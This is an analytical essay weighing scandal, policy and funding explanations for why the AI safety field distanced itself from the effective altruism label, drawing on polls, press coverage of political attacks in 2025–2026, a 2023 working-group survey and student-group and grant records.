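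AI safety therefore scored at most about a third of a point higher than effective altruism, but 1.25 points higher than longtermism. Rethink Priorities estimated that 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. An organisation that wanted to please the British public would have had a good reason to stop saying "longtermism" but only a slight one to stop saying "effective altruism". This fits Barnes's 2023 list, where most of the changes involved the word "longtermism". These ratings differ from the earlier tests that MacAskill cited in 2022, in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well.

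Some people expected the EA names to do better than they did. Rethink Priorities opened betting markets on six of the results, and the bettors got four wrong. For instance, they gave "effective giving" a 72% chance of beating AI safety. If effective altruists made the same mistake, they overrated their terms relative to the alternatives, even if many also exaggerated how much FTX had hurt them.

People in the British study saw descriptions as well as names, so they may have preferred the description of AI safety to that of EA. AI safety was not among the nine names in the American study. None of the pilots therefore compared the names "AI safety" and "effective altruism" on their own, as a visitor would see them at the top of a website. Rethink Priorities also warned that the samples were too small to detect modest differences and that other descriptions might give different results.

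Liking a term is also different from acting on it. The British respondents liked pandemic preparedness and AI safety about equally, but were much more interested in learning more about AI safety. Each respondent rated several items and so was partly comparing them, whereas a student at a university fair may see only one stall. Rethink Priorities said that estimating how many people would join a movement would require showing each person just one name.

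Voters who expect AI to cause extinction don't seem to do much about it either. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but 25% both thought so and left AI out of their two most important issues. The remaining 2% or so are roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, 6% put AI in their top two, so expecting extinction apparently makes hardly any difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue. If so few of these voters prioritize AI politically, fewer still will change careers because of it, and AI safety groups can't assume that 63% of Americans are potential recruits.

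### How people entered the field

If the mainstreaming explanation is right, most of AI safety's recent growth should come from people with no background in EA. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI safety workers how they entered the field, year by year. EA's own surveys ask how people discovered EA, so they leave out AI safety workers who never discovered it.

Some anecdotes fit the mainstreaming explanation. A commenter on Barnes's post described meeting someone at EA's 2023 London conference who hadn't realised that people would discuss AI safety there. People usually come to AI safety through EA, but this person had already done an AI safety fellowship and attended the conference because somebody suggested it.

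*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy. Mainstreaming should bring recruits like these. But the interviewers looked for experienced career changers, so they would have found some whatever the overall pattern. The 13 called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Perhaps the field is still easier to enter for people who already have friends in it, and many of those friendships will have begun through EA.

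Better data may already exist. In the comments on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, an organiser offered to privately share the results of a survey of 70 people about which arguments for AI risk had convinced them. Fellowships can survey many more people. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the research fellowship asked its roughly 2,200 applicants in 2026 about their earlier involvement in AI safety. If MATS also asked what first made them take AI risk seriously, and whether they had been involved in EA before then, a few years of answers would test the prediction well.

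Even a large majority of newcomers without EA backgrounds would not prove the mainstreaming explanation, because specialist student groups and interested machine learning professors would also bring in such people. The order of events would help to tell these explanations apart. If mainstreaming is responsible, newcomers should have started worrying about AI because of the news, a product or their job, and looked for a programme afterwards. If recruiters are responsible, many should have joined a group or course first and started worrying there. In *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, an organiser reports that AI safety groups attracted more engagement than EA groups at the same universities, but those students might have joined before or after they became worried.

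### Why deny a connection that is merely unnecessary?

Mainstreaming can explain why people stop mentioning EA, but it has trouble explaining why people with long histories in EA deny or play down the connection. The commenter who compared EA to a university explained well why people leave, but graduates don't usually claim to know little about their university. People who worried about AI early should now want to boast about it. Most Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so having warned about it in 2014 is a credential, and people who hide where they learned to worry give up some of the credit.

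*The Soul of EA is in Trouble* suggests that AI safety now needs alliances too large for a "niche ideology". A researcher who wants the support of churches and trade unions may not want to explain to them why some effective altruists care about shrimp. This could make people evasive about EA even without a scandal. But the British respondents liked EA nearly as much as AI safety once they had read a description of it, so being niche doesn't seem to do much harm with ordinary listeners, though it might do more when an opponent provides the description.

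The timing of the best-known denial doesn't fit well with the idea that a new rise in public alarm had made EA superfluous, either. Daniela Amodei called "effective altruism" an outdated term in March 2025, when Americans' worry about extinction was close to its recent low and their attitudes to AI had been improving. This is weak evidence, because it is a single interview and Anthropic had by then been hiring people from outside EA for years.

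MacAskill's account of private conversations is more informative. When he showed drafts of his 2025 argument to long-standing effective altruists who now work on AI, they expressed "an intense love of EA" but said they were busy. Being busy would explain why they don't write for the EA Forum, but it wouldn't explain giving a journalist an evasive answer, since a candid one takes no longer.

Mainstreaming can explain the denials only if something else, such as FTX or politics, made the connection to EA damaging. By September 2026, mainstreaming was itself making that connection more politically damaging. Nolan and Forlini describe how opponents of AI regulation attack EA to discredit the public's much broader anxiety about AI. This tactic is worthwhile only because so many people are anxious, and it gives anyone who advises a government on AI a strong reason to deny being an effective altruist.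 But it came too late to explain why people were already denying it in 2025.

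## Testing the policy explanation

Someone who advises a senator on AI is useful only if other people believe the advice is independent, and belonging to any movement makes that harder to believe. An adviser on oil drilling who belonged to Greenpeace would have the same problem, even if Greenpeace had never had a scandal. According to the policy explanation, AI safety gave up the EA label for this reason. The label does little harm to a mathematician at a research institute, but as more of the field's work moved into government, it could harm more of the field's people.

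### Why government work discourages labels

Part of the burden falls on the office that takes in the adviser. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) describes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, as a 1970 law allows. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022. Asked about the fellows, a spokesperson for Senator Richard Blumenthal insisted that he makes "his own, independent decisions", and one for Senator Martin Heinrich said that Heinrich "is the decider". A chief of staff who wants to avoid such questions can choose a fellow from another organization.

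Advisers also need to be welcome in both parties. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In the 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, about 70% of effective altruists lean left. If Republicans came to see the fellowship as a left-wing credential, Horizon could lose the nine Republican placements, which are 60% of the total.

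Opponents of a bill can also attack the people behind it, which is easier than explaining what is wrong with the bill. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND whom Politico calls a well-known effective altruist, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND later said he asked this because the plan wasn't final. Six months later the plan appeared in a Politico article about who funds RAND.

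These incentives and some of the reactions to them predate the FTX collapse. Claire Zabel's July 2022 memo mentioned people who had to look respectable to the US government, and Jonas Vollmer had trouble with the EA name among city officials in Zurich before March 2021. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose name makes no reference to EA, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, its main funder. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy invited Horizon applicants "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but did not expect them to share "any particular worldview or affiliation". So three months before FTX failed, the largest EA-linked funder was already recruiting people for government without asking for effective altruists.

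CSET and Horizon show that the motive existed, but they can't show separation, because neither ever had "effective altruism" in its name. A university centre would probably have chosen a neutral name anyway. Careers advice with a known date would be better evidence. If an adviser in 2020 told effective altruists applying for jobs in Congress to leave EA off their CVs, FTX cannot have been the reason. A researcher should ask policy fellowships and careers charities for their old handouts.

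### Reporters trace the connections

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Three senators whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that these advisers would draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that a licensing law would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in letting donors pay people who help write laws.

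The article mentions Sam Bankman-Fried only in passing, as the disgraced founder who made EA famous. The critics' arguments don't depend on him. If FTX had been an honest company, Raji would still have thought extinction a distraction and Stretton would still have objected to the salaries. A few days later, Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, retold the story in a Fortune newsletter without mentioning FTX or EA, and the charge of covert influence was just as strong. This is also a problem for the policy explanation, because if critics mainly object to a billionaire's money, an organisation that still takes the money gains little by dropping the EA label.

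Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk. He didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Politico also noticed that the August 2022 wording about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page. Archived copies might show when Horizon removed it. If that was before 11 November 2022, FTX was not the reason, and if it was in the autumn of 2023, reporters' questions and Congress's new interest in AI are more likely reasons than a year-old bankruptcy.

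The same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) looked at founders as well as funders. Daniel Colson had launched the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) that August with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and it had already met two dozen lawmakers. Colson had recently tried to distance himself from EA, but a 2016 speaker biography lists him as co-director of a project to start EA student groups at every college. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded one of these groups at Harvard, was now setting up Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). He said he was paying for it entirely himself, which left critics only his past ties to EA to question.

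Colson is the clearest case in 2023 of someone in AI policy moving away from EA, but his reasons are hard to determine. Matsakis mentions his distancing in the same sentence as Bankman-Fried's arrest, but doesn't quote him on why he did it. He was trying to win over lawmakers from both parties, so he would have had reason to avoid EA even without the arrest. It would help to know what Colson called himself between 2016 and 2022. If he had stopped using the EA label by 2020, FTX would at most have made him distance himself more publicly.

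Four weeks after Matsakis's article, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and EA became part of a business story that people throughout technology and government were following. The Wall Street Journal described the affair as another blow to the movement, just weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction. FTX had linked EA to a crooked donor. After the board crisis, critics could also say that effective altruists with a little formal power had nearly wrecked a company in the name of safety. That account was disputed, but it was much more damaging to someone seeking a role in AI policy than to someone distributing bednets. It also didn't depend on FTX, because Altman's supporters would have looked for someone to blame in any case, and two of the directors had EA ties.

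Still, FTX had already shaped how the audience saw EA. One Reddit commenter wrote during the crisis that they had first heard of EA through the FTX scandal and had only recently learned of its interest in AI.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 the Washington Examiner published a long critical article about Horizon that did not mention Bankman-Fried. The article traced Horizon's money to Dustin Moskovitz, including $11.8 million in 2023 from his fund Good Ventures. It also linked Horizon's fellows to work on export controls for advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill to give American chip buyers priority over foreign ones, but the Examiner did not establish that the fellow was involved. In a commentary published no later than that December, the Daily Caller News Foundation complained that "EA activists"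 were framing the debate around "far-fetched science fiction scenarios".

The open campaign began in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, described EA-linked organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations would hold America back. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software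 company Palantir, called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) and compared its followers to Lenin's vanguard.

Curi and Caputo say that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House wrote the memo that circulated the following week, though news reports often call it a White House memo. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and "foreigners over citizens", and brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds". The adviser mentioned Bankman-Fried but didn't link him to any of these ideas.

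Other attacks relied heavily on Bankman-Fried. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, argued that Amodei wanted AI regulated for much the same reasons that Bankman-Fried had wanted cryptocurrency regulated, and with help from much the same people. Strom quoted a post by Innovation Council, an advocacy group with industry ties, saying that Bankman-Fried had led one of Anthropic's funding rounds. That is true, but Bankman-Fried went to prison for taking customers' deposits, and asking for regulation is not evidence that Amodei has done anything similar.

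Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that EA is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated for some time before they spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the AI industry's political groups or their investors, though some belonged to people with no known ties to the industry. Because Johnston searched specifically for attacks, the data don't measure how common they were among tweets about AI in general.

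The 2026 tweets are more useful as evidence about timing. If anger about FTX had driven the campaign, a natural time for it would have been June 2026, when the appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction. Instead, it came in the week when AI regulation suddenly looked possible. This supports the policy explanation's claim that political conflict makes the label damaging to use. The tweets can't have caused people to drop the label in 2023, although some people in policy may have foreseen such attacks.

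### How effective altruists and AI safety groups answered

The Centre for Effective Altruism can't easily drop the name, and its head, Zachary Robinson, chose to defend it. In the AFP article that eNCA republished, he said the attacks had made the public curious about EA and that the movement should use that interest to explain itself better. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose essay on a child drowning in a pond helped inspire the movement, also defended EA by name in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He pointed to $1.4 billion directed to charities that are expected to save more than 340,000 lives. He added that effective altruists had warned about AI for a decade and that recent break-ins by AI agents had shown they were right.

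Groups that work in government answered differently. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". Praising EA would have undermined this defence, which rested on Horizon's independence. Johnston conceded that well-funded groups were promoting concern about AI but argued that their critics were running a concerted messaging campaign of their own.

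In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has worked on AI policy, thinks AI safety is in practice becoming a separate movement, since it has its own recruitment programmes and many people join because they care about AI. Olvera also reports that many people who work on subjects like chips and cybersecurity "would rather not be called 'AI safety'". This is one person's impression of a social circle, but it fits the policy explanation well. The term "AI safety" has nothing to do with Bankman-Fried, so if people began to avoid it as AI became a partisan subject, they were avoiding political trouble rather than association with his fraud.

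Olvera was also trying to protect EA's reputation from part of AI safety. The article calls people who think AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity "a loud minority" and stresses EA's work on malaria, lead poisoning and housing. Some effective altruists in global health already wanted this kind of distance in 2022.

### Supporters who find EA too close to AI companies

Trump's allies accuse EA of trying to stop AI, but some people who want to stop AI have the opposite complaint. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that EA has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. The same magazine published an essay by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.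 From the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) describes EA as Silicon Valley's justification for its own wealth.

Raji made a related point in 2023 when she said that licensing would help the companies linked to Moskovitz. Anthropic's plan to go public strengthens the complaint because its founders have pledged donations. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence therefore have a reason to reject the EA label even if they never meet an official. An AI safety group that keeps the label may lose both Republican allies who think it wants to halt AI and activist allies who think it doesn't.

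### Comparing the grounds of attack

| Ground | Example | Does it depend on FTX? | Would dropping the label help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Strom on Anthropic's early funding | Yes | A little, but records of investments and grants remain |
| Hidden funding | Politico on Horizon | No | No, and it could make matters worse |
| Predictions of doom | Daily Caller News Foundation on "science fiction scenarios" | No | Hardly, because the group's own warnings are public |
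| Partisanship | The memo that Curi and Caputo obtained | Partly | Yes, if the group also has staff and donors from both parties |
| Closeness to AI companies | Williams | No | A little, if the group also refuses the companies' money |

Partisanship depends partly on FTX because Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors to the Democrats, and Strom holds those donations against Amodei too. But 70% of effective altruists would lean left even without Bankman-Fried.

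Dropping the effective altruism label helps an organisation most against the charge of partisanship. If AI safety organisations chose their labels with politics in mind, those that need votes or jobs from both parties should have dropped it first, and groups that only do technical research should have had less reason to drop it.

### Counting mentions of FTX

A researcher could measure how much FTX contributed to these attacks by collecting articles, columns and official statements from 2019 to 2026 that criticise EA, or criticise an organisation for its ties to EA, and recording what part FTX plays in each. The study should count reprinted pieces once and leave out neutral explanations. Scribner, for instance, mentions the fraud in a line of background, but none of the officials quoted brought it up.

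A simple count of mentions would mislead, so coders should use four grades:

- 0: the text doesn't mention FTX or Bankman-Fried.
- 1: the author mentions FTX only to identify EA, as Politico did.
- 2: the author uses FTX as one piece of evidence among several.
- 3: the argument would collapse without FTX, as Strom's would.

Coders should read the text itself and ignore its keywords, which an editor may choose to attract searches. For example, Townhall's keywords for *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026) include "Sam Bankman-Fried" and list "fraud" twice.

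How the researcher finds the texts matters just as much. After the OpenAI crisis, two effective altruists who disagreed about FTX's importance each did a quick count. One searched the web for "Effective Altruism OpenAI" and found that every top result mentioned FTX. The other searched Twitter and found no mention until the 36th tweet. The first then tried Twitter and found three mentions in the top ten, so the second sorted by date and found none in 40. Search engines and social networks rank results differently for different people and change them daily. A random sample from a fixed news archive would avoid this. If the true share were 40%, 19 out of 20 samples of 200 texts would give a figure between about 33% and 47%.

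If most attacks scored 2 or 3, FTX would clearly be useful to the attackers, but it might not be what made them hostile. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) begins its case with Bankman-Fried. But it also says that a colleague called EA "the devil" in 2019, and that Torres came to agree within months. Without FTX, Torres would presumably have attacked EA anyway and begun with something else.

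If most attacks scored 0 or 1, critics evidently had enough to say without the fraud, as the policy explanation predicts. FTX could still have contributed, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know, and some may have heard of EA only because of FTX. The trend would be more informative than the average. Attacks from before November 2022 would show which objections already existed. If the share scoring 2 or 3 was high in 2023 and had fallen by 2026 while the number of attacks rose, politics had replaced scandal as the main source of hostility.

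### Whether the pressure needed FTX

Even if FTX had not collapsed, there would almost certainly have been a fight over AI regulation, and people would have looked into who was behind each bill. That scrutiny might even have been worse for EA, because Bankman-Fried would still have been a famous billionaire who gave heavily to both Democrats and work on the long-term future. Politico's reporters would have found his money in Washington alongside Moskovitz's, and Sacks would have had a bigger "complex" to attack. Policy groups would have had good reason to keep EA out of their names, as CSET did in 2019.

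FTX may still have turned an obscure name into a usable insult. A politician attacking a movement that few voters have heard of needs a quick way to show that it is bad, and "the movement of Sam Bankman-Fried" is one. Politico explained EA to its readers that way in October 2023. An official who read the article would have had a reason to avoid EA before learning anything about Horizon, and no official had that reason in 2021.

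By 2026, critics could use "effective altruism" as an insult without invoking Bankman-Fried. The Pentagon's slogan set it against "Americanism", and the memo's author relied on references to shrimp. FTX therefore probably did most to make the label a liability in 2023, when people such as Colson were deciding how to describe their pasts. It contributed much less to the attacks of 2026, which were mainly about regulation.

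### When distancing looks like concealment

Dropping the label can also draw accusations of concealment. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that using Horizon to pay fellows suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, EA or AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote a White House document on AI rights, said of the network, "It's all kind of hidden."

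*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) relies almost entirely on discoveries of people's past ties to EA. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter calling for a slower pace of automated AI research, with help from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Wang linked Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, to an EA Forum account opened in 2015, a talk at an EA conference in 2016 and a job from 2024 to 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley joined Longview, so the grant is very weak evidence about Hedley. The forum account and the talk had always been public, but Wang could present them as findings because Guidelight doesn't call itself an EA organisation.

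Whether silence is wise depends on how likely it is that somebody will look. Let *L* be the cost of openly admitting an EA connection, *H* the cost if someone else reveals it, and *p* the probability that they do. Silence is cheaper only if

*pH* < *L*

If being exposed does two and a half times as much damage as admitting the connection, silence is the better choice as long as *p* is below 40%. FTX made silence more attractive by raising *L*, while the political fight over AI made it less attractive by raising *p*. In 2021 hardly anybody checked the pasts of AI policy staff, but by October 2026 writers at a Stanford student newspaper were reading old forum accounts. For people in prominent policy jobs, *p* may now be close to 1, in which case the safest course is to state an EA background plainly and name their donors. The political fight would then give people a reason to admit their EA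 background, though still not to call themselves effective altruists.

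## Testing the funding and student-group explanation

The funding and student-group explanation is mostly about people who never become involved in EA, whereas the scandal and policy explanations are about people who have an EA past and some reason to drop or hide it. A first-year student at MIT can join an AI safety reading group, meet a research mentor through it and find a job in the field without attending a single EA event. Funders had to decide to pay for this, and the best record of their thinking dates from the spring of 2023.

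### The 2023 working group

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, now its chief executive, invited seven people to consider whether EA should recruit less under its own name and more for particular causes. Claire Zabel, James Snowden and the group's organiser worked at Open Philanthropy. The others were Max Dalton and Nicole Ross of CEA, Niel Bowerman of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and William MacAskill. The organiser later attributed the wider debate among effective altruists to the FTX collapse, rapid progress in AI, and growing mainstream acceptance of worries about AI risk.

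The group met only twice, partly because its members struggled to find disagreements that would affect what anyone did. Afterwards, eight people answered an anonymous survey that used scales from 0 to 10.

| Question or proposal | Answers |
|---|---|
| Shift outreach from EA to particular causes (5 = no change, 10 = shift all of it) | Mostly 6 to 8, with one 3 |
| Damage to the EA brand from FTX and associated events (5 = moderate, 10 = catastrophic) | 3 to 6, average 4.5 |
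| Replace at least one of CEA's three annual conferences with one on existential or AI risk | 7 to 9, average 7.9 |
| Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety community-building generously | Seven agreed, one was neutral |
| Avoid big media campaigns about EA itself | Seven agreed, one disagreed |
| Much EA outreach understates, in a problematic way, how far existential risk motivates it | Six agreed, two disagreed |
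| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on existential risk | Five agreed, two disagreed, one was neutral |
| Rename the EA Forum | Three agreed, five disagreed |
| Stop funding the organisers of EA groups | Seven disagreed, one was neutral |
| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0 to 3 |

Most of the group wanted to move effort towards particular causes while keeping the EA name. If embarrassment about FTX had been their main motive, at least some of them would probably have supported giving up the name, but nobody rated that option above 3. FTX most easily explains their reluctance to seek publicity for EA. It doesn't explain why six of them thought EA outreach was not fully candid about existential risk, a worry Zabel's memo had raised before the collapse.

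The survey is strong evidence because its eight respondents had a large say over EA's recruiting budget, its conferences and its best-known careers service, so their opinions could soon become policy. They also answered anonymously and within months of the events, before they had much time to forget their reasons.

But nobody asked them how much FTX had changed their minds. A member could have rated the damage at 4 and still favoured AI-specific outreach mainly because of it, or rated it at 6 and favoured such outreach since 2021. People who run a movement also have an interest in describing a retreat from its name as strategy. The eight had also just discussed the subject together, so their answers were not independent.

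The organiser also reported that Open Philanthropy's team for growing the longtermist side of EA expected to spend proportionally more on particular causes and less on EA, and that this move "was already underway independently". Here "independently" means independently of the working group, which began in March 2023, so the move could still have been a reaction to FTX. Zabel led the team, and her memo makes an earlier start more likely. A grant of about $2 million that Open Philanthropy made in June 2022 to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, also makes an earlier start more likely. The money came from a budget called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)".

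One grant doesn't establish a trend, but a researcher could check for one by sorting each quarter's grants from that budget before November 2022 according to whether the recipient recruited for EA or for AI safety. Grant records would be better evidence than the survey because funders can't revise in hindsight what they paid for in 2021.

An organiser from EA's New York group noticed that the working group's ideas could lead to two different outcomes. CEA could put on a conference about AI risk, which would change the name but still bring people into the field through an EA-run channel. Or new organisations without the EA name could replace the existing ones, which the organiser feared would waste infrastructure that had taken years to build. Students had already begun to set up new organisations at universities.

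### Student groups before and after FTX

Harvard's AI safety group is older than the scandals. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that students had founded it "last spring", at least five months before FTX failed. The group had its own name, but *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* appeared on the EA Forum. One reader there was glad to see "different types of EA-aligned student groups". Another wondered whether presenting AI safety as an interesting problem would have worked if the group's founders hadn't done "the standard outreach first".

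MIT's group is harder to date. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, published just before 4 December 2022, the organisers of both groups reported growing in three months from a single reading group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students to two large organisations. That growth began at the start of September, so MIT's group probably also began before the collapse, although its programmes started late in the term.

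The groups' introductory course is better evidence than either founding date. It attracted more than 230 applicants, and about 130 enrolled. Participants had reached the eighth week's material when the organisers wrote their update, so the course must have started by about mid-October. Most of these students therefore applied before FTX failed and before ChatGPT existed, so neither event can explain why they chose a course on AI safety.

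The organisers advertised in advanced computer science and mathematics classes and through groups of friends. They presented AI safety as a set of interesting technical problems that also happened to be extremely important, and said they wanted people to have reasons besides effective altruism (EA) to work on it. They deliberately separated recruitment from EA, with the stated purpose of attracting technically skilled students.

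They also had resources that few student clubs have. Harvard's group had its own office. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on their topic, and more than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week. Two retreats brought students together with staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research (an AI safety research non-profit) and Open Philanthropy.

EA-linked funders paid for much of the later growth through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a non-profit that supports the Harvard and MIT groups. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists a $550,000 grant in November 2023 for work with Harvard students, after another grant that March. In October 2024 Good Ventures gave $1.17 million towards both groups' running costs. These two grants and two smaller ones listed in Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building*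 total about $2.2 million.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy handed funding for most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a specialist field-building organisation. It had already passed funding for EA groups to CEA. Its reason was administrative, since it generally prefers to move small grant programmes elsewhere when it can. As a result, students starting EA groups and students starting AI safety groups now applied to different organisations for funding.

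Kairos supports organisers through its Pathfinder fellowship. According to *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, the fellowship offers mentoring and pays for expenses ranging from computing power to pizza, and graduate students can also apply for a stipend. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries.

In July 2026 only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States had an AI safety group, according to AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*. The initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for students who might start groups at the rest. It says potential founders usually hear about the available support by reading a lot online, through a personal recommendation or at an event such as EA Global. So EA's conferences still help produce the AI safety groups that are replacing EA groups.

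The AI Safety Seeding Initiative also cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups as an influence on their careers more often than anything else. This is good evidence that student groups matter, but most of these people had presumably belonged to EA groups, because AI safety groups were still so new. The first few cohorts from AI safety groups are only now able to show whether those groups produce as many committed researchers as EA groups do.

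### Five applications to one

In 2023 an organiser who had helped set up MIT's AI safety group, and had previously run Stanford's EA group, reported that AI safety programmes at MIT had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes, with similar amounts of outreach. The ratio was higher among applicants with relevant skills. Around two dozen students who had done well in international competitions or had significant research experience took part in the AI safety programmes, while very few took part in the EA programmes. The organiser believed that the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly lower ratios.

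The organiser thought EA's reputation had deservedly taken "a big hit", but that the scandals had affected students at top universities much less than expected. Most of these students saw FTX as a story about cryptocurrency, which fits the campus surveys. If so, students preferred AI safety for other reasons. Someone who enjoys machine learning has a reason to attend a course about it, and professors and graduate students are more likely to help with a technical group.

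Another of the organiser's reasons was that paying student organisers, renting offices and holding retreats at large venues look strange for a group that calls itself altruistic, but less so for one about technology. Anyone who wanted to spend heavily on recruiting students therefore had a reason to prefer the AI safety name, and that reason would have applied in 2021 too.

The comparison was uncontrolled, since students chose which programmes to apply for and the programmes differed in much more than their names. Many MIT students were already studying computer science, and ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the academic year. The quality of the organisers may also have mattered. If the most capable ones moved from EA to AI safety, applications would have followed them even if students didn't care about the name. A member of CEA's groups team worried at the time that if all the best organisers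 chose one kind of group, the other could become irrelevant. The person making the comparison was also arguing for more money for AI safety groups.

Applications are also an early measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 students apply to an AI safety programme and 20 to an EA programme. If 15% of the first group and 60% of the second eventually work on AI safety, the programmes produce 15 and 12 people, a much smaller gap than the fivefold difference in applications. A real lead could shrink in this way, because about 60 of the 130 students on the joint course were still taking part by the end of November 2022, and MIT's programmes lost more students than Harvard's. The organiser also acknowledged that many of the people likely to have the most impact had come to AI safety through EA and might not have joined an AI safety group first.

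In a fairer test, the same organisers would invite a random half of a student mailing list to an EA course and the other half to an AI safety course of the same length, with equally good food and teachers. This would measure the appeal of the subject and its name together. To measure the effect of the scandals, somebody would have needed to run the test in both 2021 and 2023.

### Lost reputation and lost money

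FTX's collapse sharply reduced funding for AI safety groups as well as damaging their reputation. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, from November 2022, Open Philanthropy said it expected to raise its standards for grants because many more projects would now need its money. It paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist EA community growth for about a month. It was also raising its standards because a fall in Meta's share price had reduced its own resources and the number of longtermist projects was growing.

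Open Philanthropy then invited grantees who had lost FTX money to apply, while warning that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. According to its grant record, which excludes grants to organisations, it gave $753,162 to help individuals among them change careers. Small donors also gave less readily. EA Funds had only 6% more donors in December 2022 than in November, compared with an average rise of 36% over the previous five years. One reader objected that such figures were consistent with an FTX effect but did not prove it, and reduced advertising or a weak economy could account for part of the smaller rise.

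The loss of FTX money probably increased AI safety's dependence on EA, if it had any direct effect. A research group that lost its FTX grant in November 2022 had few other funders to approach, and the largest was another EA-linked foundation. The loss therefore cannot explain a separation in funding, but it might explain one in recruitment, because that foundation was moving towards AI-specific projects and now had more influence over which projects survived.

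How much difference this made depends on where FTX's money would have gone. By mid-2022 the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million. It classed $34 million of this as effective altruism and $20 million as AI. If it had given $100 million a year from 2023 to 2025 in the same proportions, EA would have received about $77 million in total and AI about $45 million.

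Losing FTX would have reduced EA's share of total funding even if no other donor had changed its mind. Suppose all other donors together gave $20 million to EA and $40 million to AI (invented figures). With FTX's actual grants included, EA would receive $54 million out of $114 million, or 47%. Without them, it would receive $20 million out of $60 million, or 33%. A researcher who saw this drop might conclude that donors had turned against EA, even though the only change was that one donor had gone bankrupt.

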